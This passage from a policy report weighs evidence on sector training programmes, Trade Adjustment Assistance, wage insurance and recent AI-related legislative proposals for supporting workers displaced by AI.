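The few programmes that do far better than the average are nearly all sector programmes, designed with employers in one industry. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) examined four sets of randomised trials with 6,465 participants in total.

One of the four studies tested WorkAdvance, a model that four organisations used in New York, Tulsa and north-east Ohio. Staff first screened applicants. Depending on the organisation, people needed sixth- to tenth-grade reading and maths or a high school diploma, and some had to pass a drug test. They also had to attend interviews and information sessions, which probably filtered out the less motivated. Those admitted spent 5 to 12 sessions, usually full days, on general preparation for work, then 2 to 32 weeks learning an occupation, normally for a certificate that employers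 in the industry recognise. Staff then helped them find a job and tried to stay in touch with them and their employers.

Per Scholas, the New York organisation that trained people for IT jobs under WorkAdvance, ran a 15-week occupational course. Year Up gives 18- to 24-year-olds six months of classes and then a six-month internship, often at a large company. Project QUEST in San Antonio pays for one to three years of health-care training at local colleges and supports the trainees, mostly Hispanic women, while they study.

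The table shows gains in annual earnings relative to applicants who passed the same screening but lost the lottery for a place. Most figures come from Katz and colleagues. The seventh-year result for Year Up comes from Social Programs That Work, a catalogue of trial evidence run by the foundation Arnold Ventures.

| Programme | Length of training | Gain in year two | Latest gain measured |
|---|---|---|---|
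| Year Up | One year | 39% | 30% in year seven |
| Three established programmes, including an earlier Per Scholas course | A few weeks to about five months | 29% | Not followed further |
| WorkAdvance, all four organisations | 2 to 32 weeks | 14% | At least 12% after about six years |
| Project QUEST | One to three years | Lower pay during study | Still positive after eleven years |

These gains came largely from better jobs and, unlike those of the older federal programmes, have mostly lasted. J-PAL's *Sectoral employment programs as a path to quality jobs* (2022), a summary by an economics research centre at MIT, reports that WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of people working in the target industries after two years, but that none of its four sites significantly raised overall employment in 2017 or 2018. In the third year, Year Up participants earned nearly $4 an hour more than the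 control group and worked longer hours. By the standards set out at the start of this report, sector programmes do well on later earnings, but there is less evidence that they get more people into work.

Year Up is expensive, at $28,290 per participant, though employers pay 59 per cent of that in return for interns, according to Social Programs That Work. J-PAL reports that within five years society gained $1.66 for each dollar spent. That makes the programme a good investment for many young people without a degree.

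Jacobs's reservation about the figures is that sector programmes may change who gets the good jobs without adding to their number. If a Per Scholas graduate gets a help-desk job that would otherwise have gone to an equally capable person who never applied to the programme, the trial records the graduate's gain but misses the other person's loss. This problem should matter less where employers can't fill their vacancies, which is where the programmes try to place people, and more in a labour market where AI has left many applicants for each opening.

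### What screening does

The four WorkAdvance organisations took about one applicant in five, but this screening can't explain the difference in outcomes between trainees and the control group. Staff screened applicants before the evaluators drew lots to form the two groups, so both were equally qualified and persistent. The trials therefore rule out the simplest version of a common objection, that the programmes succeed because they choose people who would have succeeded anyway.

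Screening affects whom the results apply to. Nobody knows what the courses would have done for the four in five who were turned away, and some of them would probably have dropped out or failed the certificate. Screening may also make the programme work better. An employer who has hired three reliable graduates is more likely to take a fourth, and will stop calling if the organisation sends people who can't do the job. *Building Back Better Opportunities for Young Adults and Businesses* (2021), from Abt Global, the firm that evaluated Year Up, lists screening for ability to benefit among the likely reasons for Year Up's success, along with professional skills, strong support and the internships. The evaluators tested the whole package, so they could not say how much each part contributed.

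Katz and colleagues found some evidence that the training itself matters. Two of the WorkAdvance organisations, Towards Employment in Ohio and Madison Strategies in Tulsa, initially placed some people straight into jobs and later moved towards training them first. Earnings gains changed with this shift, which Katz and colleagues take as a sign that screening and job placement alone were not enough. They call this evidence suggestive, and it is only that, because the participants and the local economy could have changed at the same time.

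If governments used sector programmes to retrain workers displaced by AI, they would have to either keep the screening and leave most of those workers out, or drop it and run a kind of programme the trials have not tested.

### Why copies often fall short

The best-known failure to copy a sector programme involved the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, California. In a 1980s trial of training for single mothers from minority groups, it was the only one of four organisations whose trainees made large and lasting gains. *What's Known About the Effects of Publicly-Funded Employment and Training Programs*, a survey for the Labor Department, cites this trial as evidence that how a programme is run can be important to its success. A second trial, with young school dropouts, again found large gains in San Jose and little gain at other sites.

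The Labor Department then paid to set up the San Jose model at a dozen or so other sites, and evaluators ran another randomised trial with young people. The new sites gave them more hours of training and more certificates, but no lasting increase in employment or earnings, even at the sites that followed the original most closely. Copying the timetable and curriculum evidently did not reproduce whatever had worked in San Jose, which may have been the staff, their contacts with local firms or the strength of hiring in Silicon Valley.

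Per Scholas repeated its success even after its training course changed. Second-year earnings rose by 35 per cent among trainees who started around 2004 and by 26 per cent among those who started around 2012. The other WorkAdvance organisations did less well. St. Nick's Alliance in Brooklyn, which trained people for environmental clean-up work, produced little or no second-year gain. J-PAL suggests that the organisations' experience explains much of the difference. Per Scholas had a long record and good relations with employers, while Towards Employment and Madison Strategies were new to their industry or location and had to build those relationships.

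Later results complicate this explanation. By the sixth year, people from St. Nick's were 9 percentage points more likely than the control group to earn at least $30,000, compared with 6 points for Per Scholas. Towards Employment had no statistically significant effect on earnings. Each site had only a few hundred people, so differences like these can easily arise by chance, and it would be unwise to rank the four organisations closely. Together, they still raised earnings by 11 per cent in the fifth year, and two of them had essentially created new programmes for the trial. It is therefore too strong to say that WorkAdvance failed, though that is a fair description of the San Jose copies.

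According to Work Shift, Roodman and Massenkoff think it can take years for an organisation to build relationships with employers and learn to track which skills local firms want. The American Enterprise Institute's *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* (2023) is more optimistic about expansion but argues that it would need stable funding, patience about results and shorter routes into jobs. But a shorter Year Up would be a different programme from the one in the trial. Funding could also be a problem, because Year Up depends on companies that want interns, and if AI is cutting entry-level office work, fewer may want any.

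Sceptics also have a more general worry about relying on trials to choose programmes. *What Works at Scale?*, a review of recent trials of workforce programmes, shows that most of the programmes were small, took unrepresentative groups of participants and operated in the largest cities. Their results may not carry over to a manufacturing town whose only insurance office has just replaced its claims staff with AI. A later section discusses how quickly training could expand.

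Roodman and Massenkoff mainly recommend starting tests now, by rapidly expanding one leading sector programme for a particular group of workers and measuring the results carefully. They don't conclude that governments should abandon sector programmes. Testing now is sensible, but an experiment that began in 2027 could not show whether gains last five years until after 2032.

### Do the trials cover the right people?

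Advocates of retraining can object that the trials enrolled people unlike the workers AI might displace. Most participants were poor or young, and many had never held a steady job. Jacobs notes that people in American retraining programmes are disproportionately likely to have been homeless, to have a criminal record or to be single parents. They have little in common with a 45-year-old claims adjuster who has spent twenty years at one insurer. Few of the trials followed displaced workers as a separate group, and those that did, such as the WIA evaluation, stopped tracking them after 30 months.

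Established workers may gain more. Someone with a steady work history has usually shown that they can finish a course and hold a job, and is less likely to have the housing or childcare problems that often make people drop out. The college studies in Washington and Ohio both found lasting gains for people with recent work histories. In Job Corps, only the older participants kept their gains.

A meta-analysis summarised by CBS News found that training and similar help had larger effects for women and the long-term unemployed, and smaller effects for older workers and youths. The help also tended to work better in recessions. That seems to conflict with the results from TAA and Ohio, but both could be true if a slump is a good time to study and a bad time to finish. Established workers give up more pay to train and have fewer years left to earn it back. Jacobs adds that some people nearing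 retirement may not want to start again, and that families with no savings may not be able to take the risk, even when the government pays for the course.

The biggest difficulty is replacing the pay that an established worker has lost. In the seventh year, Year Up participants earned $8,251 more than the control group, a gain of 30 per cent. This put their average earnings at about $36,000 a year, including those without work. That is a large improvement for a young person who was out of school and work, but it would be a 28 per cent pay cut for someone who used to earn $50,000. Per Scholas and WorkAdvance trained people for similar entry-level jobs. According to Work Shift, Roodman and Massenkoff caution that sector programmes are not meant for skilled professionals, who may need years of retraining to regain their previous incomes.

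The objection makes the trials a poor guide to whether training can help established workers at all, but it gives little reason to think existing programmes could restore their pay. The trials are most relevant to people in lower-paid jobs. A call-centre worker on $32,000 with a high school diploma could plausibly pass the screening for a sector programme and come out earning as much as before. A bookkeeper on $60,000 would more likely need the long college courses that the trials did not cover. Roodman and Massenkoff think TAA's approach is worth considering for people who demonstrably lose their jobs to AI, because it gives them time to recover before one loss leads to others, but they regard the evidence on it as limited.

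Young people may also be among the first affected. Work Shift reports new estimates from Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment among people the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap was 13 per cent a year earlier. The researchers could not establish that AI was the cause. If it is, some of the workers affected will be closer in age to Year Up's participants than to a typical displaced worker, although many will have the degrees that Year Up's participants lacked.

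Jacobs's last argument applies to AI more than to any earlier shock. Training providers already struggle to predict which skills employers will want, and workers often move from one automatable job to another. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), a later study Jacobs co-wrote, found that WIOA rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation, though few of them had received formal retraining. Sector programmes avoid part of the problem by asking employers which skills they need now, which works well if those needs stay the same for several years. Per Scholas made its gains by training people for IT jobs, and AI systems can now do a good deal of that work.

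## The case for retraining as compensation

Someone could accept all the sceptics' figures and still want governments to pay for retraining, because they think society owes it to displaced workers. If AI makes a country richer while some people lose their careers, the people who gain can afford to compensate them, and on this view they ought to. Advocates prefer training to a cheque because it compensates workers through another job, where they can keep earning and doing work that is useful to others. By this standard, a course could be worth providing even if it costs taxpayers more than it returns, as long as it restores a fair share of what the workers lost.

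### What the winners could pay and what they do pay

The idea has a long history in trade policy. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, goes back to 1939, when the economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote that a government could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs and compensate those who lost income, so that the country could end up richer with nobody worse off. Economists turned this into a test that counts a change as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. John Hicks added a version in which a change passes if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up. Economists call the pair the Kaldor-Hicks test.

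Suppose an insurer gains $1 million by handing its claims work to an AI system, and ten clerks lose $60,000 each over the rest of their careers. The insurer could pay the clerks $600,000 and keep $400,000, so the change passes Kaldor's version of the compensation test. It also passes Hicks's, because the clerks would offer at most $600,000 to keep their jobs and the insurer would want at least $1 million to give up the change. Neither version requires the insurer to pay anything, so the change passes even if the insurer keeps the whole million and each clerk is left $60,000 poorer.

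Supporters of compensation object to that last outcome. The usual defence of automation is that it leaves the country better off overall, because the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. If they never do, the clerks are left worse off so that everyone else can gain.

A cheque for $60,000 would compensate the clerks, so the argument also needs a reason for training. Robert Feenstra and Tracy Lewis gave one in a 1994 paper on trade. Earlier work by Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman had shown that a government could, in principle, use taxes and subsidies to protect everyone from the changes in prices and wages that trade brings, without running out of money. Feenstra and Lewis pointed out that this may fail to make anyone better off when workers find it costly to move. A clerk whose subsidy keeps her pay at its old level in her old occupation loses nothing, but she has no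 reason to leave. Much of the gain from such changes comes from people moving to work where they produce more, so if too few move, there may be little or nothing to share. They concluded that governments may also have to give people an incentive to move. This supports help with moving in general, including relocation grants as well as courses, and it assumes that there is better work to move to.

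### The bargain of 1962

Trade Adjustment Assistance is the longest trial of this idea. David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers union, proposed a similar program in 1954 as a member of President Eisenhower's commission on foreign economic policy. The commission rejected his proposal by 16 votes to 1. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, introduced a similar bill, and his support helped him win the endorsement of the American Federation of Labor when he ran for president. In 1962 he told Congress that people injured by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact".

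Under the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, unions accepted lower tariffs in return for help for workers harmed as a result. Allowances and unemployment insurance together could replace up to 75 per cent of a worker's previous pay for a year, and workers who took the free training could get another 26 weeks. To qualify, workers had to show that imports had risen because of a trade agreement and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. For more than six years the government approved none of the 26 applications it received. Leibenluft blames wording that Congress had tightened during negotiations, the tariff commission's even stricter reading of it, and neglect by the Kennedy and Johnson White Houses.

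Congress loosened the standard in 1974 and required a decision within 60 days. The government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. Then Congress cut the allowances at President Reagan's request, and officials judged claims more strictly. The approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in 1981 and 1982. Far fewer people applied after that, and one expert thought many workers believed the programme had ended.

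Service workers could not qualify for TAA until Congress expanded it in 2009, during the Great Recession. The programme certified about 280,000 workers in the 2010 fiscal year, the most since 1980. Congress let it lapse in 2022. It now serves only workers approved before then, and the second Trump administration has proposed closing it altogether.

The evidence on how TAA affected participants is more favourable than its reputation, but the programme reached few of the people it was for, even in its better years. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year on average, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Even if China had caused every one of those layoffs, the programme would have covered about a fifth of the 2 million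 in those three years and trained fewer than one in thirteen. The comparison is rough because the periods don't match exactly, but a better match would hardly raise the share covered from a fifth to more than half.

Compensation was also meant to maintain public support for freer trade, and there is some evidence that it helped where workers received it. Leibenluft cites a study of the 2004 election by Yotam Margalit, who found that voters punished the governing party more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses, especially in places where more workers had been denied TAA. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that US counties with more successful TAA petitions were less likely to ask for tariff protection, while rejected petitions had no such effect. Both studies compare places that differ in many ways, but they suggest that it is risky to promise compensation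 for job losses from AI and write narrow eligibility rules later.

### How much of the loss training repays

Someone who believes displaced workers should be fully compensated has to compare the gain from training with the loss from the layoff, not just with the cost of the course.

For example, a worker on $40,000 a year whose pay falls by 25 per cent and stays there for ten years loses $100,000 in all. If she gained the $50,000 that Hyman estimated for TAA, training would make up half of that loss.

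The answer depends on the assumptions. For someone earning $27,000, the typical pay of TAA participants before the layoff, a 25 per cent loss comes to $67,500 over ten years, and a $50,000 gain would offset almost three-quarters of it. If the $40,000 worker's loss lasts twenty years, it comes to $200,000, but the gain from training stays at $50,000, a quarter of the loss, because the TAA gain had faded to nothing by the tenth year. The calculation also treats a dollar in year eight as equal to a dollar in year one, which overstates the benefit of training because the loss starts immediately and the gain comes later.

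Half the loss is a lot of money to someone earning $30,000 a year. But even under one of the most favourable American estimates of what retraining does, full compensation would require another $50,000 from somewhere else.

### Who would qualify, and for what

Several organisations and members of Congress have proposed something like TAA for AI. *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, recommends exploring an "automation adjustment assistance" programme that could grow or shrink with AI's effects on jobs. Leibenluft, a former Biden budget official, wrote his history of TAA for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, another research organisation, partly to draw lessons for such a programme. He wants it to approve people quickly and reach everyone the disruption affects. In November the centre followed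 his history with *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), which argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of AI job losses does not justify failing to help workers now.

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that ties policy responses to the unemployment rate. At around 5 per cent, it recommends measures such as grants for sector programmes and wage insurance. At around 10 per cent, it would add longer unemployment benefits and help for workers in the worst-hit industries. That help could include subsidised retraining and relocation money.

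Many of the AI jobs bills now before Congress would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* is the closest to TAA. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would combine new taxes on technology companies with higher unemployment benefits and paid routes into new jobs, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would mainly reform unemployment insurance, but would also pay "transition wages" for retraining.

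| Proposal | Who would qualify | Who would pay | What workers would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibenluft, March | All displaced workers, with automatic extra help for people in high-risk jobs | Possibly the companies and people who profit most from AI | Income support and training together, with wage insurance for older workers |
| Anthropic, June | Depends on the unemployment rate and the industry | Mostly government at first, possibly levies on AI use if unemployment passes historical peaks | Sector training and wage insurance, then longer benefits and subsidised retraining |
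| Warner's bill, July | Displaced workers, people on unemployment benefits, recent graduates and others | Owners of AI data centres, through a smaller tax break | Training accounts, with possible help towards housing, childcare and transport |
| Kelly's bill, September | People on unemployment benefits and those in the schemes it funds | Large technology companies | At least 75 per cent of previous pay for 26 weeks, and paid routes into jobs that rely on human judgement and contact |
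| Wyden's bill, October | Unemployed people, whatever caused the job loss | The federal government, for extended benefits | At least 26 weeks of benefits, and transition wages for retraining |

Wyden's bill could extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). It has three Democratic co-sponsors, including Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. Kelly's bill had none when he introduced it.

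### Who would pay

Kaldor's test assumes that somebody can identify the winners and tax them. The case for doing so was simpler for trade than for AI, because the government lowered the tariffs. With AI, private firms decide which jobs to cut, so it is less obvious why the public should owe anything to the people who lose them.

Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) argues that because federal tax policy already supports AI infrastructure, it should also support the workers who bear the consequences. His bill would suspend *bonus depreciation* on the property inside AI data centres for five years and put the revenue into a fund for workers. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the cost of new equipment from its taxable profits at once instead of over several years. On $100 million of servers, at the 21 per cent corporate tax rate, it cuts the first year's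 tax bill by $21 million. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save the owner $4.2 million a year. The total saving is the same, so the owner loses only the use of the money for a while, and the Treasury collects more now and less later. That may suit a temporary fund, but it is a mild way of making the winners pay. The Labor Department could also spend only what Congress approved in spending bills, which would leave the fund open to the political neglect that hurt TAA.

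Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax the winners more directly, through levies on digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft and one of the supporters quoted in the document, argues that the companies bringing in AI should pay to repair the harm it does. The bill would start its fund with $30 billion from the Treasury, which the fund would have to repay. If each displaced worker needed the $50,000 that training left unpaid in the illustration above, $30 billion would cover 600,000 people, less than a fifth of the Americans who lost long-held jobs for any reason between 2023 and 2025.

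Other bills would tax AI companies without paying for retraining. Representative Greg Casar wants an excise tax on tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure use. The money would fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* instead treats AI as a public resource, because its value comes from books, code, images and conversations that people have produced over generations. Large AI companies would pay a one-time tax in shares, and a public fund would use its stake to pay dividends to taxpayers and support services such as health care. Because everyone would have a claim, workers who lost their jobs to AI would get no larger dividend than people whose jobs it never affected.

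Anthropic would be among the companies paying any such levy, and it says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share". It lists taxes on tokens, computing power or revenue as candidates, but only if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, and it does not yet advocate any of them. Waiting until then is convenient for the company, though there is an argument for it: the present tax system depends heavily on wages and would run short once income shifted from workers to the owners of capital. But the principle of compensation gives no reason to wait, because someone who loses a job while unemployment is 5 per cent has lost just as much as someone who loses one in a crisis.

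Taxes on AI companies would also miss many of those who gain from AI. In the earlier example, the insurer gained from dismissing ten clerks, and its customers gain too if premiums fall. A tax on AI use would reach them indirectly, because AI companies would pass some of it on in their prices. But a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses and dismisses nobody would pay those higher prices too.

Some countries put part of the duty on the employer that saves the money. Under Germany's Protection Against Dismissal Act, a redundancy is unjustified if the employer could have kept a willing worker on after reasonable retraining. The French Labour Code allows a dismissal for economic reasons only after the employer has made every effort to train the worker and has found no suitable job to offer. Such rules don't help a worker whose employer closes, and they may make firms slower to hire. Warner's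 bill would instead offer grants to retrain and redeploy staff to employers that signed an agreement with the Labor Department setting targets, pay standards and rules for consulting workers. Employers that broke the terms would have to repay the money.

American unions won a version of this compensation by bargaining in the 1960s, when some firms set up "automation funds" run by labour, management and outside experts. Leibenluft describes how the leaders of the fund at Armour & Company, a meatpacker, learned after early difficulties to combine relocation help, retraining and government services. He concludes that such funds softened job losses but did not make up for all of them. They depended on strong unions, which few office workers facing AI have.

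### Did AI cause the layoff?

TAA's early years show what can happen when workers must prove why they lost their jobs, and AI could be harder to prove as the cause than imports were. A firm might let ten clerks go in the same quarter that it bought an AI system, lost a large client and promised its shareholders lower costs. Its managers might not know how many of the ten would have stayed without AI. Even with trade statistics, TAA's investigators could reach different answers on similar cases.

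One answer is to decide eligibility by occupation. In 2019 the Century Foundation, a think tank, proposed extending TAA to automation using a Labor Department list of affected occupations, together with information about the particular layoff. Leibenluft similarly suggests that people who lose high-risk jobs should qualify automatically, with a fixed limit on how many days approval can take. A list would be faster than an investigation, but it would probably have to rely on AI exposure scores and would share their weaknesses. Better data would help, and Congressman Steven Horsford has introduced a bill to collect figures on AI-related layoffs, hiring and retraining (*Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*).

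Warner's bill would not require workers to show that AI was the sole or main cause of their job loss. The Labor Department would instead set priorities using indicators such as unemployment claims, wage records and hiring of new entrants. This is probably the most workable answer, but it weakens the argument for retraining as compensation. If a tax on data centres pays to retrain a shop assistant whose employer went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI, the winners from AI are compensating someone it did not harm.

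Leibenluft accepts that trade-off. He thinks TAA's designers worried too much about helping the wrong people and so missed many of the right ones. He also thinks it would be perverse to give someone who loses a well-paid job to AI much more than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. He would raise support for everyone first and treat any AI programme as a supplement. President Nixon made a similar case in 1973, when he proposed phasing out TAA in favour of better unemployment benefits for all. On this view, the case for retraining as compensation becomes largely a case for a better safety net, partly funded by AI companies. Some supporters would be happy with that, but it gives up the idea that workers displaced by AI have a special claim.

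### When the compensation is a course

Most compensation costs the recipient nothing. Someone who wins damages after an accident doesn't have to give up a year's income to collect them, but a displaced worker who enrols in full-time training often does. TAA trainees gave up roughly $10,000 just after losing their jobs, when they could least afford it.

The usual reply is to pay people while they study, as TAA did and Wyden's transition wages would. Leibenluft thinks income support and training should come together and that either alone is unlikely to succeed. But one set of grants in Warner's bill, for degrees and certificates, would charge students and current employees a third of the cost when they enrol and another third if they don't finish. For a $13,000 course, roughly the average cost in the trials, that would be about $4,300 to start and another $4,300 for dropping out, perhaps to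 take a job. The training accounts for displaced workers have no such charge, but a displaced worker who used the degree grants as a student would have to pay it.

Paying people to train also leaves out those who can't or don't want to train. Fewer than half of the workers who qualified for TAA enrolled. For long periods, far more people took the income support than the training, and officials responded by tying the support more closely to training. Leibenluft reports that many workers still declined, either because they could not find good training or because they did not think it worth their time. Some of them may have been right, since a 61-year-old with a bad back, for example, may lose more from two years of study than she could earn back.

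Under the Century Foundation's plan, displaced workers could choose whether to retrain. All would get at least a year of extended benefits, and those who needed a second year to finish a course would get one. Workers within two years of retirement could get two years of support without training. This treats older workers much better than TAA's rules did, and it makes retraining one form of compensation among several. Unions would still rather keep the jobs. By the 1970s they were calling TAA "burial insurance", and Leibenluft worries that it gave politicians an excuse not to limit job losses.

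## The case for replacing lost income first

A displaced worker's most urgent problem is usually money. Rent or a mortgage payment falls due within weeks of the layoff, and a full-time course makes the shortfall worse. Some economists and policy advisers therefore want governments to replace lost income before paying for courses, by supporting people while they look for work or topping up their wages if they take a lower-paid job. They also want people back in work quickly, since those who stay out longer tend to earn less when they return.

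### How wage insurance works

Suppose a 52-year-old man loses a $50,000 job and takes another at $38,000. Wage insurance on TAA's terms pays him half of the $12,000 gap, or $6,000 a year, for up to two years, without requiring him to take a course. In the first year he has $44,000. TAA limited total payments to $10,000, so in the second year he gets the remaining $4,000 and has $42,000. In the third year he is back on $38,000, unless he has had a rise or found a better-paid job.

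The payment gives him a reason to accept jobs he might otherwise refuse. A job paying $30,000 would bring him $40,000 in the first year, so he gives up more by holding out for something better. TAA's rules also favored workers who found jobs quickly. The two years began when a worker found a job or when ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first. Someone with six months of benefits who took a year to find work could claim for only eighteen months.

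### What it did for workers just over 50

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, the programme's minimum age, using data on 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. These workers are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference in later work and pay at 50 probably comes from the rule. Comparing people who received the payments with people who didn't would prove little, because only workers who had taken a pay cut could claim.

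Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, and some people stop working as a result, so the economists compared workers with approved TAA petitions to those whose petitions had failed, who faced the same disability rules but could not claim wage insurance. Two years after the layoff, the share in work rose by 8.8 percentage points at age 50 among approved workers and fell by 7.7 points among rejected ones. The difference of 16.5 points is the estimated effect of wage insurance. As a check, they repeated the test at 55, when the disability rules loosen again but wage insurance stays the same. Employment among approved workers fell at that age, as it should if the method is sound.

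Eligibility raised the chance of being in work by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect disappeared after four years. In total, eligible workers spent nearly four fewer months out of work. Excluding the payments, they earned $18,260 more over the four years than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630. About two-thirds of the gain came from spending more time in work.

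That is a large gain from a cheap programme, but it covers a small part of the loss. The approved workers had averaged about $45,000 a year before the layoff, or $180,000 over four years, so those who missed the age limit were roughly $112,000 short. Wage insurance recovered about a sixth of that shortfall, or just under a fifth including the likely payments.

Hyman and colleagues estimate that the government gained $10,818 per eligible worker, slightly over half from lower spending on unemployment benefits and the rest from extra tax revenue. The payments probably cost about $2,970 per eligible worker and the administration $149, which leaves the government about $7,700 better off. For comparison, they cite estimates that unemployment insurance is worth between 40 cents and a dollar to recipients for each dollar of net public cost, and that TAA's training is worth $2.70.

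The main doubt is whether a larger scheme would do as well. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for this one, and employers did not know which applicants were eligible. In Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), the same economists warn that employers might offer lower pay if they knew that many applicants had subsidies. If an employer cut the $38,000 offer above to $36,000, the worker would lose only $1,000 in the first year, because the government would pay the other $1,000.

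Trials abroad were less encouraging. A Canadian experiment paid 75 per cent of the gap between workers' old and new wages for two years. It had modest effects, partly because workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks and many could not. A German scheme for people aged 50 and over required them to apply before starting the new job, and few did. The American programme had neither rule, and more than 40 per cent of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks. A scheme for workers displaced by AI would probably do better without a tight deadline.

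### Longer unemployment pay and cash

Wage insurance helps only people who have found a job. Unemployment insurance covers the months before that, and every state already has it. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an economist's article in The Argument, recommends strengthening unemployment insurance instead of designing subsidies for workers displaced by AI, because nobody knows who they will be. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists. Radiology jobs have since become more popular than ever, so a wage subsidy for radiologists would have gone to people who didn't need it.

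The existing unemployment insurance system would need a lot of repair. Only about one unemployed American in four receives benefits, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, and in some states fewer than 13 per cent do. The usual objection to longer or more generous benefits is that people will take longer to find work. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, reports that such effects are generally limited and matter less if AI makes jobs scarce. They are not zero, though. If unemployment insurance is worth less to recipients than it costs the public, that is probably because some of them return to work, and to paying tax, later than they otherwise would.

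Marinescu proposes two programmes for different futures. One would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The other would pay everyone a small amount in cash, funded by a tax on the digital sector. The government could increase the payment if jobs became scarce across the economy.

Large universal payments have fewer supporters among people who expect most jobs to survive. Molly Kinder, who studied AI and work at the Brookings Institution until June, objects in Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* that a cheque big enough to replace a software engineer's salary would leave police officers and builders little reason to turn up for work. A reader of The Argument's article argued that unemployment insurance's time limit and weekly job-application requirement make little sense if there are no jobs, and that removing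 them would turn it into a universal income.

### What the proposals for AI would pay

In May, Horwitz and Moller (2026) proposed a version of this approach in *AI Disruption Plan*, written for the think tank Third Way. The federal government would temporarily make up part of the lost pay for workers over a certain age who had to take lower-paid jobs because of AI. The plan would also set a national minimum for unemployment benefits and extend them when layoffs rise. Taxing investment income more like wages would raise about $40 billion a year towards the cost.

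Gene Sperling, in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, would offer wage insurance to displaced workers of any age, whatever caused the layoff. Sperling, who ran the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, shares Leibenluft's worry that an AI-only scheme would favour well-paid workers over lower-paid people who lost their jobs for other reasons. He would still accept, as a first step, a five-year programme for workers displaced by AI, funded by AI developers and by employers that use AI to cut jobs.

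High earners are a problem for either plan. Kinder describes a former aid official and a semiconductor engineer who each earned about $200,000. Neither lost the job to AI, but she thinks they show what could happen to specialists who do. The official could become a teacher, but would take a 60 per cent pay cut to about $80,000. TAA's wage insurance excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000. The engineer now drives for Uber and makes $30,000 to $40,000. Even if TAA had counted driving for Uber as a new job, he would have reached the $10,000 limit in under two months. Replacing half his lost pay without a limit would give him more than $80,000 a year, which would be hard to defend to taxpayers who earn $50,000.

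Kinder calls wage insurance for older workers "a must" and wants a much more generous safety net. Robert Litan, who has argued for wage insurance since the 1980s, has also published a costed scheme in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

### Keeping people in the jobs they have

Kinder would rather prevent the loss of income than replace it. She says people worried about AI want to keep their jobs and are not asking for a cheque or retraining. She would use tax and regulation to make employers do more to retain staff or find them other work before dismissing them. She also proposes a fund that industries would pay into if they cut young workers. Employers would get the money back only by offering white-collar apprenticeships.

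Sperling would also give tax advantages to firms that use AI to support their staff. He cites an estimate that the United States taxes labour at about 26 per cent and software and equipment at about 5 per cent, a gap that encourages firms to replace people even when the saving is small. He points to IKEA, which gave routine calls to an AI system and retrained many of its call-centre workers as interior design advisers.

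A plain subsidy for keeping staff would be simpler, but much of it would go to jobs that were never at risk. Suppose a firm with 100 clerks plans to dismiss ten, and the government offers $5,000 a year for each clerk it keeps. If the offer saves all ten jobs, the government spends $500,000 a year, or $50,000 per job saved. Kinder's fund avoids some of this waste because it charges industries that cut jobs. But it could discourage firms from hiring young people they might later want to let go.

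No subsidy helps for long if AI does the work for a tenth of the cost. Keeping workers on makes more sense where the firm has other work they could learn, as IKEA did, and in that case retention is a form of retraining.

### What advocates of training reply

People who favour training can point out that the man on $38,000 is still $12,000 a year short after his payments stop. If the gap lasted ten years, he would lose $120,000, and TAA's wage insurance would have covered $10,000 of it.

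Another objection to wage insurance is that it pushes people into worse jobs. Hyman and colleagues found no such effect. Workers just too young to qualify went back to jobs paying about 62 per cent of their old earnings. Eligible workers did no worse, though the insurance did little to raise their pay. This is probably because two effects cancelled out. Eligible workers were willing to accept lower offers, but they also searched sooner, and employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for longer.

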